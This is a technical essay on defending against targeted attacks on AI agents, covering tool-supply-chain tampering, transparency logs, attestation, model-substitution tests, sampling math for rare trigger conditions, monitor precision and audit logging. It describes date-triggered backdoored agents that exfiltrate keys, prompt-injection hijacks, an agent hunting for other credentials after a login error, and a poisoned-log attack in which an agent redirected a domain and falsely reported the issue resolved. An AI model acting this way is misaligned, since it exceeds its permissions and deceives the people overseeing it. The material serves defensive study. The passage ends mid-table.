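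The workstation rebuilt this collection of packages about once every two days. If an attacker hijacked one package for three hours, a machine on that schedule would have about a 1 in 16 chance of rebuilding during those hours and picking up the malicious version. The other machines would stay clean, even though nobody had chosen which machines to infect. An administrator who tried to reproduce the problem the next day would probably fail.

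Corelight then installed five servers from lock files with hashes and started them directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, every list of installed packages matched the one from installation day. But frozen software doesn't receive security updates. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched.

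As a compromise, a company can wait before it accepts a new version. A two-week wait would have kept out version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, because Koi's report appeared eight days after its release. The wait would also delay urgent fixes, and it would not help against a harmful line of code that goes undiscovered for a month. A hash also does not protect against changes on a vendor's server or behind a link, because the local file stays the same.

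Vendors can sign tools as well as models, which helps users detect imitations. If Postmark had signed its official releases, users who checked for its signature would have caught the imitation when they first installed it, before its developer had added anything harmful. A check for that developer's own signature would have passed every version, including the malicious one.

The harness can also prompt the user to approve a tool again when its description changes. The model reads the description to determine what the tool does and how to call it, so an attacker can plant instructions in it. The harness stores the description the user approved, compares it with the current one each time the tool loads, and shows the user any difference.

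This check helps against targeted attacks because it runs in the target's own session. If a server sends altered text only to finance staff, the clerk's harness will detect the change. But the check misses descriptions that were already malicious when the clerk first approved them, and changes to the code alone, such as the extra line in postmark-mcp, which required no change to its description. Frequent requests would also add to approval fatigue, and there seems to be little evidence on how well users judge such changes.

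### Logs that make a special version visible

A vendor can sign two versions of a tool and send one only to the finance company. Both signatures are valid, and if the company received the special version from the start, the tool's hash never changes. The company would have to compare its copy with other customers' copies to discover the difference.

A transparency log makes that comparison public. The vendor must add the hash of every release to an append-only list, and customers' software installs only releases whose hashes are on it. The vendor can still make a special version for one customer, but everyone can see its entry. The log doesn't show what the version does, so somebody has to notice the unexplained entry and ask about it.

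Most such logs arrange their entries in a tree. The log hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains:

$$h_{\text{parent}}=H(h_{\text{left}}\,\|\,h_{\text{right}})$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The last hash is the log head. Changing any past entry changes the head, so this short string identifies the whole history. Because the hashes form a tree, the log has to supply only about 20 of them to prove that a release is among a million entries.

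A dishonest log operator can show the target a version of the log that includes the special release and show everyone else a version without it. This attack is called a split view. Each version is consistent by itself, so the target's software accepts the special release.

Comparing log heads exposes the attack. If the clerk's computer and a stranger's computer both hold signed heads for 5,000 entries, the heads must be identical, and any difference proves that the operator lied. If one log is longer, the operator must supply a short proof that it begins with the shorter one. An operator presenting a split view cannot produce that proof.

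The operator also can't rejoin the two histories after the attack, because the clerk's log contains an entry that the public log lacks. So an attack on the afternoon of 31 March would leave permanent evidence if the clerk's computer saved the head it received that day.

The comparison must include someone outside the target group, since all 50 finance employees would see the same false log. One solution is for the user's software to require countersignatures from witnesses, independent parties that check that a log only grows and countersign its heads. But an attacker who steals a witness's key could countersign a false head. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that this is hard to detect because witnesses keep no history of what they signed. One project therefore protects the keys with custom hardware.

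### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Customers of a hosted service never receive its software, so they have no file to compare with a log. Instead, the server has to prove what it is running. In remote attestation, a chip in the server hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. Tinfoil (2025) describes an AI service whose client software compares this hash with an entry in a public log.

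Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than the user's Apple device can run. It combines attestation with measures that hide who is making each request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists "non-targetability" among the system's five requirements. This means an attacker should be unable to go after a particular user's data without attempting a broad compromise of the system, which defenders would be likely to detect.

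A request goes through these steps:

1. The device attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
2. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, which distributes work among servers, offers a small set of them without knowing who the user is.
4. The device checks each server's attestation and encrypts the request only to servers running software listed in the public log.

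Apple designed this to protect private data, but the design also makes it harder to alter the replies to a chosen user. If an attacker controls 1% of the servers and can't steer requests, a particular clerk's payment request has roughly a 1% chance of reaching one of them. To be fairly sure of intercepting that request, the attacker would have to control most of the servers. IronCore Labs, a security vendor, notes that an attacker might still be able to target a region.

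The protection depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the relay operators do not collude with Apple. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names the operators as Fastly and Cloudflare, and explains that together with Apple they could identify a user and send that user's request to a compromised server.

Small mistakes can also undo the anonymity. The same essay describes a flaw that the security firm Trail of Bits found in Meta's comparable system for WhatsApp. A malicious server could give each user a different encryption key and then recognise the user by that key. This is much like a split view, and Apple guards against it by publishing its keys in the log. In Google's version, NCC Group (2025) found that timing differences in the relay might reveal the identities of targeted users under particular conditions, though it rated the flaw hard to exploit.

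The hardware must be secure, because a compromised chip could sign a false attestation. In 2025, researchers broke three widely used protection systems, from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, using physical access to the machines and less than $1,000 of equipment. This matters more to PCC now that it has expanded beyond Apple's own chips and data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes new servers in Google Cloud that use NVIDIA and Intel hardware for the most demanding work, including agents' tool use. Apple keeps an append-only record of these machines and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation from two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026.

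Outsiders must also be able to understand the software in the log. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code, and researchers can't rebuild the programs from source to confirm that the two match. Trail of Bits warned Meta about the same problem, because changing one instruction could be enough to add a backdoor. The device's side of Apple's system is also closed, and Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues were the first to reverse-engineer it, in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026).

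Apple promises to publish each program within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it has made related updates available. A release logged on 2 January could therefore stay unpublished until early April, after an attack on 31 March. The log would preserve the program's hash, so investigators could later confirm which program had run, but nobody outside Apple could have inspected it before the attack.

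### Testing which model an API serves

Most hosted models offer no attestation, so customers can judge them only by their replies. The usual interface is an API, through which the harness sends text to the model and gets text back. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test of whether an API serves the promised model. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy, then measures how far apart the two sets of replies are:

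$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here *p* and *p′* are replies from the trusted copy, *q* and *q′* are replies from the API, and *k* is the number of positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. If both sets come from the same model, replies should match across the sets as often as within them, and *D* will be close to zero.

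With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and hidden watermarks, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (models offered by particular providers) and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Providers often compress models to save money, so a difference doesn't imply an attack.

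The test also detected light fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester might therefore notice that a provider had swapped in a backdoored model even if no test prompt contained the trigger, provided the tester was served the altered model.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting another model on only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test failed when the provider did this on 20% of requests. They call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" in their revised abstract and consider hardware attestation as an alternative.

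Newer tests can detect lower rates of substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each reply would be if the promised model had written it, adjusts for the provider's temperature setting, and counts the replies that still look out of place. The tester needs the promised model's weights to compute the scores. With 200 requests costing less than 16 cents, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the settings where the researchers compared the tests, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of a newer one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) never caught it. But API-TAIL failed completely, even with 400 requests, in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

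*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) detects model substitution with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones it reliably gets wrong. In simulations, it caught 95% of cases at a substitution rate of 15%, and in the field it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tool calls a model chooses, which is closer to how agents work. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

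All these tests assume that the tester sees some of the substituted replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a provider that uses a substitute *R* in place of the promised model *P* on a fraction *ε* of requests. In a targeted attack, that fraction depends on the user *u* and the time *t*:

$$Q_{u,t}=(1-\varepsilon_{u,t})\,P+\varepsilon_{u,t}\,R$$

If the provider randomly substitutes another model for 10% of requests, a tester who sends 200 requests gets about 20 replies from the wrong model. If the provider substitutes only for finance staff on the afternoon of 31 March, *ε* is 1 for them during that time and 0 for everyone else. A tester outside that group receives replies only from *P*, so any alarm the test raises is false. Sending two million requests instead of 200 would not help the tester learn what the finance staff receive.

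A provider can also make its behaviour depend on whether it is being tested. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a relay may recognise test prompts and send them to the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions that passing Gao and colleagues' test does not guarantee faithful service beyond the samples tested.

The finance company could run the test throughout the day from the clerks' own accounts, using prompts that resemble ordinary work. The test would then have a fair chance of catching a model swap on the afternoon of 31 March. It would not catch a router that keeps the same model but changes one account number in the model's reply. It could also miss a change to the prompt, as in the Grok incident. API-TAIL treats an added system prompt as legitimate because honest providers add them too.

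### A condition inside the shared files

Logs, attestation and non-targetability can help ensure that everyone gets the same software, but they don't help when the condition is inside that software. The SilentCall agent, which turns malicious when the year changes, would pass all three checks. Its publisher could sign the weights and list them in a public log, and every server could prove that it was running exactly those weights.

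A condition on the user can work the same way. PCC hides the user's identity from the load balancer, but the model has to read the request, which may include the clerk's name, department and the date. A rule in the weights could act on any of these, and the attacker would not need to steer the request to a particular server.

Shared software can also fetch a setting from elsewhere each time it starts. The vendor could then give every customer the same payment tool but send one customer a different setting on 31 March. The log would record the tool but not the setting. PCC prevents its servers from loading additional code while they run, but an ordinary MCP server has no such restriction.

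Identical files help testers because the condition is in every copy, so they can look for it by reading the code or trying to trigger it. If a vendor instead sends a special version to one company, testers elsewhere have no malicious code to examine.

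## How many tests and samples it takes to meet a narrow condition

A tester with a copy of the target's software can meet a hidden condition only by acting as the right user at the right time. The number of attempts this takes depends on whether the tester picks users and times at random or works through them in order.

### The sampling formula

Suppose the agent carries out its payload in a share *p* of sessions, and a tester reviews *n* sessions chosen at random. Each session is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one malicious session, the tester needs that probability to be 5% or less:

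$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

In the finance example, where the attack affects 50 of 20,000 employees for six hours in a quarter, *p* is one in 144,000, so the tester would need to review about 431,000 sessions.

The formula also works in reverse. After *n* harmless sessions, the tester can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand harmless sessions therefore can't rule out a rate just under 0.3%, which is over 400 times the rate in the finance example. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.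 *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives an example in which 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but a system that fails once in 200 trials would still produce such a run 22% of the time.

All this assumes that sessions are independent, the agent always carries out the payload when the condition is met, and the reviewer always recognises it. If the agent carries it out 80% of the time and the reviewer recognises 90% of those cases, the effective *p* falls by 28% and the number of sessions needed rises to about 599,000.

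The formula also assumes that the tester draws sessions from a period that includes the activation window. If the company tests only in January, *p* and ln(1 − *p*) are both zero, and no number of sessions is enough.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to predict behaviour too rare to show up in a small test. The method estimates the probability that each test query will produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries. This probably wouldn't work on a well-made backdoor, because queries that don't meet its condition all have probabilities near zero and reveal little about queries that do.

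### Reviewing a sample of real sessions

If each employee has ten sessions a day, spread evenly around the clock, the quarter has 18 million sessions and the attack affects 125 of them. Suppose the company reviews a random 1%, or 180,000 sessions. The chance of missing all 125 is

$$(1-0.01)^{125}\approx 0.28$$

For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the company must review 2.4% of sessions, or about 426,000. This is slightly below the formula's answer because the company never draws the same session twice. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts in large sets of records, also notes that ignoring this effect is conservative.

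How the company draws the sample affects its chance of catching the attack. If it kept every session from a random 1% of employees, it would have a 60% chance of including none of the victims, because they all belong to one small department. If it kept every session from one random day in the quarter, it would have a 99% chance of missing the attack.

Sampling only the sessions of people who can pay suppliers works far better. The attack affects one in 360 of their 45,000 sessions, so a sample of about 1,080 is enough. The company can choose this group by asking who could lose it the most money, even if it has no reason to suspect the finance department.

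A review of past sessions still finds the attack only after the agent has sent the payments.

### Paired runs with the clock moved forward

A tester can instead create the condition by running the same task twice on a copy of the system and changing one thing between runs, such as the date, user, organisation, region or set of tools. The request, memory, files and model version stay the same. The tester then compares what the agent did, such as which account number it paid, rather than the wording of its replies, which will vary even without the change.

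In the finance example, the tester would connect the copy to a dummy bank, set the clock to 3 p.m. on 31 March, log in as a finance clerk and ask the agent to pay an invoice. The matching run would use a date in January or an employee from another department. A tester who already suspects the condition needs only a few runs.

A tester who doesn't know the condition has to work through the possibilities. If the company has 50 job roles, testing each on every date in a year takes 50 × 365 = 18,250 runs. At a minute per run, that takes about 13 days on one copy of the system, or about three hours on 100 copies. Adding a third condition with 20 possible values, such as the region, raises the total to 365,000 runs, or about two and a half days on 100 copies.

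That is fewer runs than the 431,000 random sessions, and each one is sure to test a new combination. But the count leaves out the time of day. One run at 9 a.m. on each date would miss an attack that starts at noon. To be sure of hitting a six-hour window, the tester needs a run every six hours, or four times as many runs. An attacker can also choose a date more than a year away.

The tester can cover the third condition without adding runs by keeping the 18,250 combinations of role and date and rotating through the regions, so that every region also appears with every role and every date. Software testers call this pairwise testing. It triggers any attack that depends on two of the three conditions, but has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering one that needs a particular role, date and region together. It also helps to start with the roles that can do serious damage. If only three roles can pay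 suppliers, testing each one every six hours for a year takes 4,380 runs.

Moving the clock is hard because every source of the date has to agree. If the system prompt gives the date as 31 March but the newest emails are from January, the model has conflicting evidence and the attack may not start. A false date can also cause logins and security certificate checks to fail. A tool on its vendor's server uses the vendor's clock, which the tester can't change.

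### How often to repeat each run

A single run can miss the attack even when the condition holds. The sampling formula gives the number of repeats needed if *p* now stands for the attack success rate:

| Attack success rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack |
|---|---|
| 99.6% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 17.8% | 16 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

One run is enough for a backdoor as reliable as SilentCall's. Instructions planted in text usually succeed less often. For these, the table's figures are too optimistic because repeats of the same attack are not independent.

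In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used planted text to try to make an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet do five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The average reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder than others, and repeating an attack helps little when it has almost no chance of working.

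Success also rose more slowly than the table predicts in attacks on a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The table would predict 95% by the 16th. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from a few repeats of many different tasks than from hundreds of repeats of one.

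This also affects how to read a perfect score. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a test of Claude Code in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 planted-text attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. But if an attack that fails once tends to fail every time, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the limit is about 4%.

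Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks written for the model under test can succeed much more often. In the 2025 experiments, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised the success rate from 11% to 81% by developing new attacks for the model they were testing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later, larger effort in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and hijacked every model at least once.

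Models have since become harder to hijack, so testers need more repeats to see the failures that remain. Anthropic reports that in one evaluation without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Even if attempts were independent, a tester would need about 8 runs at the first rate and 80 at the second. Testing each of the 18,250 combinations of role and date 80 times would take almost 1.5 million runs.

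### Telling a real difference from chance

Agents make mistakes without any attacker, and a large set of paired runs will include some. If the agent accidentally pays a wrong account once in 1,000 runs, the 18,250 runs would contain about 18 such errors, perhaps alongside one real attack. To tell them apart, the tester can repeat each suspicious combination ten times, which takes fewer than 200 extra runs. An attack with an 80% success rate would succeed in about eight of the ten repeats, while an accidental error would be unlikely to recur.

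This works because a wrong account number is rare and easy to recognise. A payload that makes the agent's work slightly worse is harder to separate from chance. The security company CrowdStrike looked for that kind of difference in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). It gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 system prompts that differed only in whom the code was for, such as a bank, a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

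The model's code was vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt named no organisation or place, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad result, because it gave no figures for most of the other versions of the prompt.

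A rough calculation supports that concern. Each version had 250 runs. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of eight points or more, in either direction, in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four of the 120 comparisons with the baseline. The figure for Tibet is therefore weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike's overall case is stronger because it found significantly less secure code for several related subjects. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

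The best way to settle such a question is to retest only the few most suspicious versions, using new tasks. The second test involves only a few comparisons, so a striking result is much less likely to occur by chance.

A real difference doesn't show that anyone planned it. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which affected unrelated work.

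### False alarms in live monitoring

Live monitoring doesn't require anyone to guess the condition, but the monitor also has to check many harmless actions. At the 1.73% false-positive rate of SilentCall's monitor, a million harmless calls would raise 17,300 false alarms. If the monitor also caught all 125 malicious payments, those payments would make up 0.7% of the alerts.

The share of alerts that are real is called precision. As with a model hub that scans thousands of checkpoints for a few edited ones, it falls when attacks are rare:

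$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here *π* is the share of cases that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious cases that the monitor catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. In the test by Pallakonda and colleagues, 3,181 of the 10,007 calls were malicious, so the same monitor had a precision of about 96%. A million calls is also a low estimate for the company. If the monitor checked just one call in each of the company's 18 million sessions, it would raise about 311,000 false alarms in the quarter.

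Most published tests have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test cases. It also calculated how several detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were attacks. At that rate, one detector that looked good by the usual measure raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

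The same detector's precision also fell from 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary to 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A finance department has many harmless sessions that resemble attacks, because real suppliers change banks and ask for urgent payments.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another. A monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request still worked on the second benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it caught 88% of hijacked sessions there and flagged 3.8% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. At the attack rate in the finance example, its precision would be below 0.02%.

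*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that try to predict unethical actions. It requires 70% precision, with at most a quarter of malicious cases missed. Because it assumes that 8% of cases are malicious, a monitor can meet this standard with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. If malicious cases were as rare as in the finance example, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about two in a million.

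People reading the alerts can't be expected to reliably pick out the real attacks. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and those who had answered 50 or more requests rejected it only about 5% of the time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but an analyst reading 17,300 alerts with almost no real attacks among them would have even less reason to stay alert.

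The company should also count its alerts by the hour, because a narrow attack produces all of its alerts at once. If the 17,300 false alarms were spread evenly over the quarter, about 48 would arrive in any six-hour period. On the afternoon of 31 March there would be 173. The spike would be noticeable even if nobody had read the alerts, and it would be clearer still if the company counted only the finance department's. Counting alerts wouldn't help against an attacker who wanted only one large payment.

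### Checking fewer actions

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to check only actions that could do serious harm. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without a check, and sends riskier actions, such as shell commands, to a classifier. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier's fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and its slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

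The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. At these rates, the classifier would catch about 104 of the 125 malicious payments and raise 4,000 false alarms per million harmless calls, for a precision of 2.5%.

Auto mode also makes false alarms less disruptive. The agent responds to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

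For payments, a simple rule may work better than a classifier. The harness could hold any payment to an account that the company hasn't used for that supplier before. If each of the 45,000 finance sessions includes one payment and 1% of the legitimate payments go to a new account, the rule would hold about 450 legitimate payments and all 125 malicious ones. Checking these payments would take about six phone calls a day on average, and more than one in five calls would uncover an attack.

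### Comparing the request, the plan and the action

A monitor can also compare what the user asked for, what the agent planned and what it did. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called ReAgent that does this. ReAgent first compares each action with the reasoning the agent wrote before it. When the task is finished, it has the agent reconstruct the user's request from the reasoning alone and compares the result with the real request. An attacker's payload is more likely to pass the first check if the reasoning mentions it, but then the reconstructed request is less likely to match the real one.

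The researchers tested ReAgent on agents that managed files, edited databases or shopped online, with triggers such as the word "update". On the database task with GPT-3.5-Turbo, ReAgent missed only 2–4% of attacks, while the other defences missed at least 90%. Across all the main tests, it missed 2–48% of attacks and flagged 3–24% of harmless behaviour. Even 3% is higher than the false-positive rate of SilentCall's monitor.

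ReAgent also has difficulty detecting a harmful action that fits the user's request. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that always buys Adidas when a user asks for sneakers. A payment to the wrong account is hard to detect for the same reason. ReAgent relies on the compromised model to check itself, so an attacker who controls the training could try to train the model to pass. Comparing the account number with a supplier list that the agent can't edit would avoid both problems.

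### Decoy credentials and limits on permissions

A decoy credential is a password or access key that looks real but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any attempt to use it raises an alarm, so false alarms are rare no matter how many harmless sessions there are. An agent like the one in SilentCall, which uploads every key stored on the machine, would send the decoy to the attacker along with the rest. If each machine has its own decoy, the alarm also shows which machine the key came from.

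An agent can also set off an alarm when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access keys. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests for this behavior by making the agent's own credentials fail in the middle of a task while a colleague's valid ones are within reach. A company could run a similar test before deployment to see how often its agent would set off a decoy by itself.

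The company could use decoy payments to detect the attack on supplier payments. Decoy keys wouldn't help, because the attack uses the clerk's own access and steals no keys. Several times a day, the agent would pay a few pence from a finance clerk's real account to a supplier that the company secretly controls. If the money didn't arrive, the company would know that something had changed and could stop the remaining payments that afternoon. An attacker could avoid detection by ignoring small payments.

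Limits on permissions work even when no monitor recognises the attack. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the payroll company Gusto sends its agents' tool requests through a proxy that restricts what the agents can do before any classifier judges the requests. In the finance example, the payment system could refuse any account that isn't on an approved list, and require a second employee to approve changes to the list without using the agent. That employee would need to check the account details with the supplier directly, since a forged invoice could otherwise get the attacker's account onto the list. The attack would then produce a refused payment instead of a loss, but new suppliers would wait longer for their first payment.

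## What to log, and how to keep the logs trustworthy

If a wrong payment gets past the monitor and the list of approved accounts, the company has to work out what happened from records it already holds, because it can't rerun the afternoon of 31 March. The harness therefore has to record enough during the session, and the easiest way to decide how much is enough is to start with the questions an investigator will ask.

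### Fields that answer an investigator's questions

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who was the agent working for? | User ID, plus department, job role and region at the time |
| When did it happen? | Time in UTC, the user's time zone, and the date given to the model |
| Which model, under which instructions? | Model requested, model the provider reported, system prompt version and hash |
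| Which tools did it have? | Tool versions and their descriptions as served in that session |
| What did it read? | Each retrieved text, with its source |
| What did it remember? | Each memory read or written, with its origin |
| What did it do? | Each tool call, with its arguments and result |
| Who approved it? | The approver, the time, and the exact text on the approver's screen |
| Did this user get a different version? | Rollout group and settings |

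The log should record the user's department and job role at the time of the session. If it stores only a user ID, an investigator who looks the user up later will find their current department. In an attack on finance staff, a clerk who has since left finance would then look like a victim from outside the target group.

Each log entry needs three time fields. The first is UTC, the world's reference time, which lets investigators put events from different systems in order. The second is the user's time zone, because attackers usually think in terms of local office hours. London's clocks go forward on 28 March 2027, so noon there is 12:00 UTC in February but 11:00 UTC on 31 March. Comparing activity at the same UTC hour on those dates would therefore be an hour off in local time. The third is the date that the harness gave the model, because a backdoor like SilentCall's responds to that text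 regardless of the machine's clock.

The harness should save outside text exactly as the agent received it. A link is little use if the web server sent the agent a different page from the one everyone else sees. A tool's version number doesn't identify which description the vendor's server sent to a particular user at a particular time.

It is easy to forget to log which rollout group a user was in. Software companies often release a change to a small share of users first, which can make it hard to tell a harmless bug from a targeted attack delivered the same way.

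Here is a complete log entry for an invented session at the finance company, with the hashes shortened:

```
entry            17,911,206
session          s-7f31c2
start            2027-03-31 13:12:04 UTC
end              2027-03-31 13:12:24 UTC
user time zone   Europe/London (UTC+1)
date in context  Wednesday 31 March 2027, 14:12
user             u-10482
groups then      finance / accounts payable / London
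agent            invoice-assistant 4.2, harness build 1187
rollout          group B (10% of staff), new memory search on
model            requested ledger-large
                 reported  ledger-large-0227
system prompt    version 58, hash 9c41e0
tools served     mail 2.3, description hash 51ab07
                 payments 3.1, description hash e07d92

13:12:04  request       "Pay the March invoice from Harlow Print"
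13:12:05  memory read   m-20931, text hash 7be210
                        written 2026-09-12 in session s-1b90aa
                        source: outside email, hash c3f5d8
13:12:08  tool call     mail.search, "Harlow Print invoice March"
13:12:09  tool result   1 email, text hash 40d9aa
                        invoice £1,840.00, account ending 8820
13:12:15  tool call     payments.pay, Harlow Print, £1,840.00,
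                        account ending 4471
13:12:16  approval      shown: "Pay Harlow Print £1,840.00?"
                        approved by u-10482 at 13:12:19
13:12:20  tool result   accepted, bank reference 88301754
13:12:22  memory write  m-31177, text hash a6602f
                        derived from m-20931 and email 40d9aa
13:12:24  reply         "The March invoice is paid."

previous hash    b81f3c
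this hash        2ad47e
```

The invoice gives an account ending 8820, but the agent paid one ending 4471. The agent had also read a memory that came from an outside email in September, so that memory is the most likely cause. The approval line shows that the clerk saw the supplier and the amount but not the account number, so the clerk could not have noticed the change. The agent has since written a new memory derived from the old one, and someone will have to clean that up too.

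The harness should write each log line as the event happens, so that a crash or an intruder halfway through can't remove the earlier steps. Thousands of sessions share the same system prompt and tool descriptions, so the harness can keep long texts in a separate store, saving each one once under its hash. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agent logs grow very large and repetitive, and recommends storage-efficient methods of this general kind.

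### Summaries, samples and the agent's own account

A summary such as "paid Harlow Print £1,840" is accurate but leaves out the account number. Whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later, and a conditional attack depends on details that look routine at the time.

Engineers who monitor ordinary software often keep only a sample of its records, perhaps 1%. If the finance company did that, it would have a 1% chance of having kept the record of the session behind any particular complaint. An attack through memory involves two sessions, one in which the agent wrote the note and one in which it acted on it. If sessions are sampled independently, the chance of having both records is 1 in 10,000.

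Using rules to choose which sessions to keep is not much better. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, lists the fields that software should supply at the start of an operation for use in sampling. They cover the type of operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address. A rule based on these fields can't single out finance staff, and it is applied before the payment happens. Rules applied afterwards usually keep sessions that are slow or contain errors, so they would usually miss the malicious payment, which causes no error or delay.

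The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. SilentCall's agents never mentioned the upload in their replies. An agent without a backdoor can also give a false report. In a demonstration described in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, text planted in a firewall log led an agent that read it to redirect a company's domain to an attacker and then report the issue as resolved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. The reasoning a model writes before acting is worth keeping as a clue, but only the tool calls and their results record what it did.

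### A memory that outlives the log

The memory in the invented session dates from 12 September 2026, 200 days before the payment. If the company deletes its logs after six months, it would have deleted the log of the September session on 12 March 2027, 19 days before the payment. If a supplier asks about the missing money 30 days after the payment, 230 days after the memory was written, the logs go back only to the end of October.

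To keep the first session available, the retention period *R* has to cover the time the memory lies dormant, the time until somebody notices, and the time until the company realises it should stop deleting records:

$$R\ge t_{\text{dormant}}+t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{freeze}}$$

Another 30 days for the last step brings the total to 260 days. But the attacker chooses the first term and may know the company's policy, so no fixed period is safe.

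A better rule is to keep the record of the session that created a memory for as long as that memory, or anything derived from it, exists, and then for a further period to allow for late discovery. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats from a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends keeping the data this rule needs: a source for each memory update, a history of how stored knowledge changed, and snapshots that allow a rollback. If the agent saves a note after every session, however, the company would have to keep nearly every session record.

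The company could instead delete the full text after six months and keep only hashes and provenance, such as sender, date, session and the links between memories. This is what an investigator could find out on day 230:

| Question | Six months of full logs | The same, plus three years of hashes and provenance | Three years of full logs |
|---|---|---|---|
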